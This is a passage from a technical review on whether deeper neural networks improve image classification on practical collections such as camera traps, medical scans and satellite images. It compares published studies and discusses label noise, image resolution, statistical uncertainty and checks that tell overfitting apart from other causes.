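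Like stochastic depth, this procedure trains a shorter network for part of the time and uses the full one at the end. Comparing networks trained at full depth throughout may therefore underestimate how well the deeper ones can perform. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues kept the final depth the same in each comparison, so they did not test whether growing the network changes which final depth is best.

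## Depth on image collections made for practical tasks

Researchers collected the photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet from the web to compare methods. A hospital or wildlife agency instead uses pictures its own cameras took for a particular purpose. It usually has a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled examples, far fewer classes than ImageNet, and a pretrained network to start from. In these conditions, larger networks often do no better than smaller ones. Overfitting is one possible cause, but unreliable labels, downsized images and small test sets can produce similar results.

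### Six practical tasks and 19 pretrained networks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on practical tasks. They took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one on six image collections. The networks ranged from the eight-layer AlexNet of 2012, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to a 2019 EfficientNet with 83.4%. Four of the collections come from competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and invite people to build the best classifier.

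| Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Measure | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 15 | 14,071 | 15,215 | Accuracy | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 732 | Weighted kappa | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 5,664 | Macro F1 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma, a skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 11,592 | AUC | 0.05 |
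| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 4,279 | Accuracy | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 5,400 | Accuracy | 0.00 |

The measures differ because accuracy can mislead. Only 8.8% of the skin images show a melanoma, so a program that always answers "benign" is 91% accurate. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of true cases the network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and macro F1 averages this score over the classes. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the clinicians' grades, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it penalizes large mistakes more than small ones.

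Fang and colleagues tuned each network on each task by trying three training methods, each with four step sizes and five amounts of weight decay. They reported the best result from these 60 settings.

The last column of the table comes from a straight line fitted to the 14 networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain of 0.11 for camera traps means a network ten points better on ImageNet would be about 1.1 points better on that task. Four of the six gains were 0.05 or less. Even the two larger gains are uncertain, because the correlations were only 0.17 for camera traps and 0.26 for proteins, so ImageNet accuracy accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in the networks' scores on those tasks.

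Very small or old networks did worse, so performance levels off only once a network is reasonably good. On camera traps, AlexNet reached 63.6%, compared with 74.0% for a 50-layer residual network.

This study compares architectures that differ in width, layer type and pretraining recipe as well as depth. Since all the networks were pretrained, the results cannot show how depth affects a network trained from scratch on the same pictures.

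### Deeper versions of the same network

The full results include several pairs of networks from the same family, which allow a more direct test of depth. The table gives the change in score from the smaller network to the larger one, on the same 0–100 scale.

| Task | VGG, 13 → 16 layers | Residual network, 50 → 152 layers | EfficientNet, B0 → B4 | DeiT, tiny → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | +0.87 | +0.09 | +2.47 | +2.64 |
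| Eye disease | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.75 |
| Proteins | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +3.71 |
| Melanoma | +0.02 | +0.38 | +0.96 | +0.73 |
| Cassava | −0.54 | 0.00 | +0.73 | +0.94 |
| Satellite images | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

Only the first two pairs isolate depth reasonably well. In VGG, a family of plain networks, the 16-layer version was better on some tasks and worse on others. Tripling the depth of the residual network changed each score by at most 0.4 points, although it raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points.

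EfficientNet-B4 is both deeper and wider than B0. The two DeiT networks are vision transformers with 12 blocks each. The larger one is twice as wide and did better on all six tasks. DeiT-tiny may have done worse simply because it was too small, rather than because width matters more than depth. It has only 5.7 million weights, compared with 26 million in the 50-layer residual network.

Fang and colleagues noted that, on images of eye disease, deeper networks within a family did slightly better. They then retrained some of the networks with larger images, stronger augmentation and extra data, and submitted them to Kaggle, which scored them on hidden test images. This time the 152-layer residual network scored slightly lower than the 50-layer one, at 0.890 compared with 0.896.

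### What helped when the architecture did not

A flat curve could mean that the networks have already reached the best possible score. Fang and colleagues checked this by looking for ways to raise the scores further.

On eye disease images, random rotations and colour changes alone raised the 50-layer network's score from 0.867 to 0.900, a gain about five times the gap between the 50- and 152-layer networks. The competition's winning entry, which combined several models and used 88,702 extra images from an earlier competition on the same disease, reached 0.936. A single network from that entry scored 0.927. The plateau at about 0.89 as layers were added therefore came from how the researchers trained the networks and the data they used.

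Augmentation helped only in some cases. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, raised the 50-layer network's accuracy on camera traps from 72.0% to 73.6% when used during fine-tuning, but made no significant difference to the DeiT networks. Pretraining with AugMix, another augmentation method, improved the 50-layer network's ImageNet accuracy, but the resulting network was slightly worse on camera traps.

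A different source of pretraining data helped more. CLIP is a group of models that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. The best of them, a large vision transformer, beat all 19 ImageNet networks on every task, and on camera traps it reached 83.2% against 78.5% for the best of the 19. It is also much larger than most of the 19, so Fang and colleagues compared ImageNet and CLIP pretraining on networks of the same architecture. CLIP pretraining raised the score of a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 72.1% to 77.8% on camera traps, but slightly lowered its score on eye disease. It raised the 50-layer residual network's scores on camera traps, proteins and cassava, and lowered them on the other three tasks.

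CLIP's own 101-layer residual network did better than its 50-layer one on four tasks, but it was 1.4 points worse on proteins and 0.2 points worse on cassava.

### Pictures from the web and pictures taken for a purpose

These results contrast with those of an earlier paper, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018). It fine-tuned 16 networks on 12 image collections, including CIFAR, textures, and photographs of food, cars, pets and flowers. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96. The networks included residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, whose ImageNet accuracy rose with depth (76.9%, 78.6% and 79.3%), so added layers probably helped on these collections.

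The figure of 0.96 looks stronger partly because Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's results over all 12 collections, which removes much of the noise, while Fang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task. Averaging does not explain the whole contrast, however, because Fang and colleagues also found a strong relationship with ImageNet accuracy when they ran their procedure on CIFAR-10 alone.

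They considered three other explanations and rejected them:

- **Number of classes.** The practical tasks have between 2 and 28 classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten and still showed the strong relationship.
- **Size of the training set.** The two groups of collections are of similar size.
- **Number of weights.** Larger networks did not do consistently better on the practical tasks, so weight count does not explain the pattern any better than ImageNet accuracy does.

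Their explanation is that all 12 earlier collections came from the web, as ImageNet did. A large enough training set of web pictures includes images much like those in any other web collection, but it may include few retinas or satellite views.

To test this, they measured how far each collection is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. The average distance was about 185 for the practical collections and 104 for the web collections. The two groups overlap, though. For example, aircraft photographs from the web were farther from ImageNet (183) than camera-trap pictures (163). Distance also doesn't predict which practical tasks benefit from better networks. The protein images were the farthest from ImageNet, at 231, and had the largest gain per ImageNet point.

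Networks that do better on ImageNet don't always do better on web collections either. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same architectures from scratch, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the collections fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 on collections with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that an architecture's inductive bias matters more than its capacity on small collections. Pretraining largely removes this dependence on collection size.

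### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers have varied depth more directly. In *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs*, Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 135,494 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They trained each network five times and pooled the predictions. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the five conditions, of their residual networks trained with batches of 16 and 32 images.

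| AUC | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers | 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 16 | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Batches of 32 | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.882 |

The deeper networks did slightly better. Going from 18 layers to 152 gained 0.009 with small batches and 0.014 with larger ones. Doubling the batch size gained between 0.011 and 0.025, so it helped at least as much as adding 134 layers.

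Bressem and colleagues nevertheless concluded that shallow networks can match deep ones and even surpass them. The second claim is based on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of a network's positive answers are right. VGG-16, AlexNet and the 34-layer residual network scored highest on this measure, but almost all of their lead came from one condition, atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Their scores for atelectasis were 0.73, 0.72 and 0.65, while most of the other networks scored about 0.50. When trained with batches of 16, VGG-16 and the 34-layer network also scored about 0.50. The 152-layer network beat the 34-layer one on all four other conditions, by at most 0.006. The advantage of shallow networks is therefore probably due to chance in a few training runs.

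In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 16 pretrained networks on the same collection and found that depth had even less effect. Residual networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers had AUCs of 0.862, 0.863, 0.859 and 0.863, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.014. Without pretraining, the 101-layer network's AUC was 0.005 higher than the 18-layer network's, also well within the interval. Across all 16 networks, ImageNet accuracy had no relationship with performance on X-rays. The type of network made more difference than its size. Among networks trained from scratch, the best type reached an AUC of 0.866 and the worst 0.814.

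Ke and colleagues also removed layers from pretrained networks before fine-tuning them. Cutting the last of the four stages from an 18-layer residual network made it 4.2 times smaller without significantly changing its AUC. Cutting two stages lowered the AUC by 3.7%. Late layers of a pretrained network can be too specialized to help on a new task, and the last stage seems to have contributed nothing here. The cut networks kept their pretrained early layers, so the experiment does not show that a network with so few layers would do as well if trained from scratch.

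### Eye photographs with much data and little

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares a 50-layer residual network with simple networks that have only four or five filtering layers, at two sizes of training set. One task was to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, using roughly 200,000 photographs of the back of the eye. The table gives the AUC as a percentage for the larger, more accurate version of the simple networks.

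| AUC, in % | About 200,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, random start | 96.4 | 92.2 |
| 50 layers, pretrained | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| Four or five layers, random start | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Four or five layers, pretrained | 96.2 | 93.9 |

With all the images, the 50-layer network beat the simple network by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Three repeated runs varied by only about 0.05 points, so the gap is probably real, but it is tiny given that the simple network has about a third as many weights. On ImageNet, the same two networks differ by about 15 points in top-5 accuracy.

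With 5,000 training images, the 50-layer network was 1.4 points behind when trained from random weights but 0.7 points ahead with pretraining. A deep network that overfits a small medical collection when trained from scratch may therefore be the better choice when pretrained. Comparisons of networks trained from scratch, such as those on samples of CIFAR, may exaggerate the disadvantage of depth for people who fine-tune.

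To find the reason, Raghu and colleagues examined how the weights changed during training on the medical task. The early layers of the large networks changed little, even when training started from random weights, whereas those of the small networks changed a lot. The researchers take this as a sign that the standard networks are larger than the task requires. Most of the weights in these networks are in the late layers, where they help to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the eye and X-ray tasks have only five outputs each.

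### 500 networks trained from scratch

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) covered the widest range of depths in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*. They drew 500 residual architectures at random and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other collections, which included images of cracks in concrete, coral reefs, skin lesions, power lines, museum specimens of insects, and general scenes such as streets and forests.

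The rank correlation between an architecture's error on ImageNet and its error on each of the other collections ranged from 0.97 for insects to −0.44 for power lines, so architectures that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse on power lines. The correlation for scene photographs was −0.38.

Depth was largely responsible. On power line images, scene images and CIFAR-100, error rose with the number of blocks, and the best networks all had fewer than ten blocks (about 30 layers), while the best networks on ImageNet had at least ten.

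Tuggener and colleagues found that training error also rose with depth on all three collections, so they ruled out overfitting, even as an explanation for the rising error on 8,000 pictures of power lines.

Two features of the experiment probably explain this:

- **Fixed computation.** Every network used between 360 and 400 million operations per image, so a deeper network had to be narrower or otherwise leaner. The rise in error could come from lost width rather than added depth. On CIFAR-100, error also fell strongly as total width increased.
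- **Short training.** The networks trained for only 20 epochs on power lines and scenes, and deeper networks often need longer. Tuggener and colleagues continued training the five best and five worst networks on each collection for five times as long. The worst five improved clearly on scenes, but the order of the networks changed little.

The number of classes also mattered. The correlation between depth and error was −0.21 on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, but it rose to 0.25 when the researchers kept only ten classes and 0.51 when they kept five, so depth went from slightly helpful to harmful. Cutting classes also cuts the number of images, so they made another version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. Its results resembled those on the small collections much less than the ten-class results did, which suggests that the number of classes matters more than the number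 of images.

This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who ruled out the number of classes because CIFAR-10 behaved like ImageNet. In Tuggener and colleagues' experiment, CIFAR-10 had a slightly negative correlation with ImageNet (−0.10), and pretraining changed this little. But Fang and colleagues included networks from 1.2 million to over 130 million weights and tuned each one, while Tuggener and colleagues compared networks of nearly equal computational cost with one basic recipe. Fewer classes may favour shallow networks when computation is fixed, but larger, better-tuned networks may still do better overall.

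Pretraining also shrank the differences on the power line and scene images. It lowered the errors so much that nearly every architecture did well on power lines, so depth could make little difference there.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly compare model sizes, which differ in both depth and width. *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned several sizes of large pretrained models on four medical collections. The "base" and "large" versions did best on the two smaller collections, eye photographs and mammograms, while models with more weights did best on the two larger ones, skin lesions and CheXpert. This agrees with the comparison by Raghu and colleagues, in which the larger network gained most from the larger training set when it started from random weights.

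With very few training examples, deeper networks often do no better than small ones. *ABO-Med* (2026) tested classifiers that learn a medical task from 3, 5 or 10 labelled images per class. Deeper residual networks and a small vision transformer brought no further improvement, and the developers chose a four-layer network as the best compromise. They suggest that larger networks overfit or need stronger regularization and more data. Accuracy on new images alone cannot confirm this, because a deep network that trains poorly would give the same result.

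The best depth can also differ between collections that look similar. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) used three-dimensional medical scans. A version of the 18-layer residual network had the highest AUC on scans of adrenal glands (0.839), while a 50-layer version was clearly best on scans of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells (0.851).

For camera traps, the training pictures matter more than a recent architecture. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), the general-purpose network YOLO26x identified 54.7% of African animals correctly and its predecessor YOLOv10x identified 55.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals. DeepFaune-SSA, a model made for the region, reached 90.1% on the same images. The comparison does not vary depth, but the gap of about 35 points is far larger than any difference between depths in the studies above.

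### Inconsistent labels and accuracy ceilings

Experts disagree about difficult images, and automatic labelling adds other errors. A program extracted the labels for the CheXpert training images from radiologists' written reports. Bressem and colleagues note that the program was good at recognizing mentions of an enlarged heart, with an F1 score of 0.973, but much worse at recognizing when a radiologist was uncertain, with a score of 0.727.

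Wrong training labels raise variance and can make overfitting worse. Wrong test labels limit the score that even a perfect classifier can reach. Suppose a test has two classes and 10% of its labels are wrong at random. A network that is right on 96% of images then scores 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 86.8%, and a deeper network that is right on 98% scores 88.4%. The errors lower both scores by more than nine points but shrink the gap between them only from 2.0 to 1.6 points. Random errors in test labels therefore cannot by themselves flatten the curve of accuracy against depth. Label errors do more harm if they are concentrated on the hard images, where networks of different depths are most likely to disagree.

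When a moving animal triggers a camera trap, the camera takes a burst of pictures, and every picture in the burst gets the same label, even if the animal has already left. A network can only guess the animal in those empty pictures from the background. But these pictures cannot explain why most of the ImageNet networks stopped at about 70% to 75%, because the best CLIP model reached 83%.

The satellite images, by contrast, were too easy to show whether depth helps, because the networks had few errors left to remove. Every network with more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet exceeded 98.5% on the satellite images. The 50-layer residual network made about 44 mistakes on the 5,400 test images, and the 152-layer one made about 46. Bressem and colleagues had the same problem when they tested networks on X-rays of COVID-19 and other kinds of pneumonia. All the AUCs were between 0.98 and 0.998, and only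 15 test images showed COVID-19.

Having several experts label the test set can give a more reliable ceiling on measured accuracy. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* compared predictions both with the labels of the radiologists who first read the images and with the consensus of three radiologists. If deeper networks do better only when scored against the consensus, the original labels were too unreliable to show their advantage.

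### Image resolution

Shrinking an image can remove the detail that determines its label, and adding layers cannot recover it. The first signs of diabetic eye disease include tiny red dots. In the 587-pixel-wide photographs that Raghu and colleagues used, a dot might be four pixels across, but at the common input size of 224 pixels it would be one and a half. Bressem and colleagues reduced chest X-rays from between about 2,000 and 4,300 pixels on a side to 320, and they warn that this may hide a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air beside the lung.

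Deeper networks need more memory per image, so researchers who use them may have to use smaller images or smaller batches. A shallower network trained on full-resolution images could then do better even if the deeper one does not overfit.

CLIP includes two versions of its large vision transformer with the same depth and width, but one takes pictures 224 pixels wide and the other 336. With the larger pictures, accuracy on camera traps rose from 80.0% to 83.2%, and the F1 score on proteins rose from 0.669 to 0.713. Tripling the depth of a residual network had changed these scores by 0.09 and 0.14 points.

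How a network divides the picture also matters. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* tested transformers that split 28 × 28 pixel pictures into patches one, two or four pixels wide. On all seven two-dimensional medical collections, these transformers beat residual networks with 18 and 50 layers, even when the residual networks received 224 × 224 pixel pictures.

### How large a difference chance can produce

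If a network classifies 80% of the 732 eye-disease test images correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 732), or about 1.5 percentage points. Another 732 images from the same clinics could easily give a score one or two points higher or lower. A one-point gap between networks of different depths amounts to about seven images, so it is weak evidence that one depth is better.

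Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard cases. The comparison depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 37 such images, and the deeper network is right on 22 and the shallower one on 15. If the two were equally good, each of the 37 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. Kornblith and colleagues used a test of this kind.

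In Ke and colleagues' results, the interval for a single network's AUC was about 0.014 either way, but the interval for the difference between the full and shortened 18-layer networks was only 0.006 either way. Two depths may therefore differ in AUC even if their intervals overlap.

Scores vary by chance between training runs as well as with the choice of test images. Fang and colleagues list two sets of 50-layer runs on eye disease that seem to use the same settings. The best run scored 0.896 in one set and 0.900 in the other. At a larger step size, two matching runs scored 0.861 and 0.844. These differences are similar to or larger than the 0.006 gap between the 50- and 152-layer networks, so that gap cannot show which depth is better.

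Reporting the best of many settings also distorts the results. If 60 equally good settings had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would look about 1.2 points better than it is. Tuning every network equally keeps the comparison roughly fair, but the winning scores are still too high unless researchers choose settings on one set of images and report scores on another.

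Chance can hide a small benefit of depth, but it is unlikely to hide a large one on six tasks at once. Chance also doesn't explain all the differences between networks. On five of the six tasks, Fang and colleagues predicted a network's score better from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five tasks than from ImageNet accuracy alone. Some networks suit practical images better than others, for reasons that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture.

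### Checks that tell overfitting from other causes

When a deeper network does no better on new images, a good first step is to compare training errors, which helps distinguish optimization problems from overfitting. If training error rises with depth, as in the experiments of Tuggener and colleagues, then longer training, pretrained weights or wider layers are more likely to help than more data. Fang and colleagues' result tables contain only scores on held-out images, so it is unclear from them whether either problem caused the flat curves.

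When labels are unreliable, low training error does not show why added depth has stopped helping, because a network can memorize wrong labels at any depth. To investigate, a researcher can train each depth on, say, a quarter, half and all of the images, with the same number of updates, and plot the test error. If the deeper network does worse on few images but catches up as images are added, it was overfitting, and more data should help further. The eye photographs of Raghu and colleagues follow this pattern for networks that start from random weights. If the curves for both depths are flat and at the same height, the limit is probably the labels, the resolution or the pretraining. Training again on larger images, or having a second expert label a few hundred test images, can distinguish these causes.

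Each depth also needs several random starts. Tuggener and colleagues trained two architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10, one that had done slightly better than their average architecture and one that had done slightly worse. The results hardly overlapped, so a single run was enough to tell the two apart. Differences between depths in fine-tuned networks are often much smaller, so one run may not be enough. Five runs per depth give a usable estimate of the spread, and the extra fine-tuning takes little compute for a few thousand images. The researcher should also use a different division into training and test images for some of the runs, because repeating only the random start doesn't show how much the results depend on the division.

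The runs can then serve as an ensemble. If averaging predictions helps the deeper networks clearly more than the shallower ones, variance was limiting the deeper networks. In the cassava competition, the winner's three best-known networks scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%, and their ensemble reached 91.3%. Higher accuracy was therefore possible than any of the three achieved alone, although combining different architectures also evens out their different biases. Training each member on a different four-fifths of the images also averages out the effect of which images were used for training. If averaging then helps neither depth, overfitting is an unlikely reason for the flat curve.
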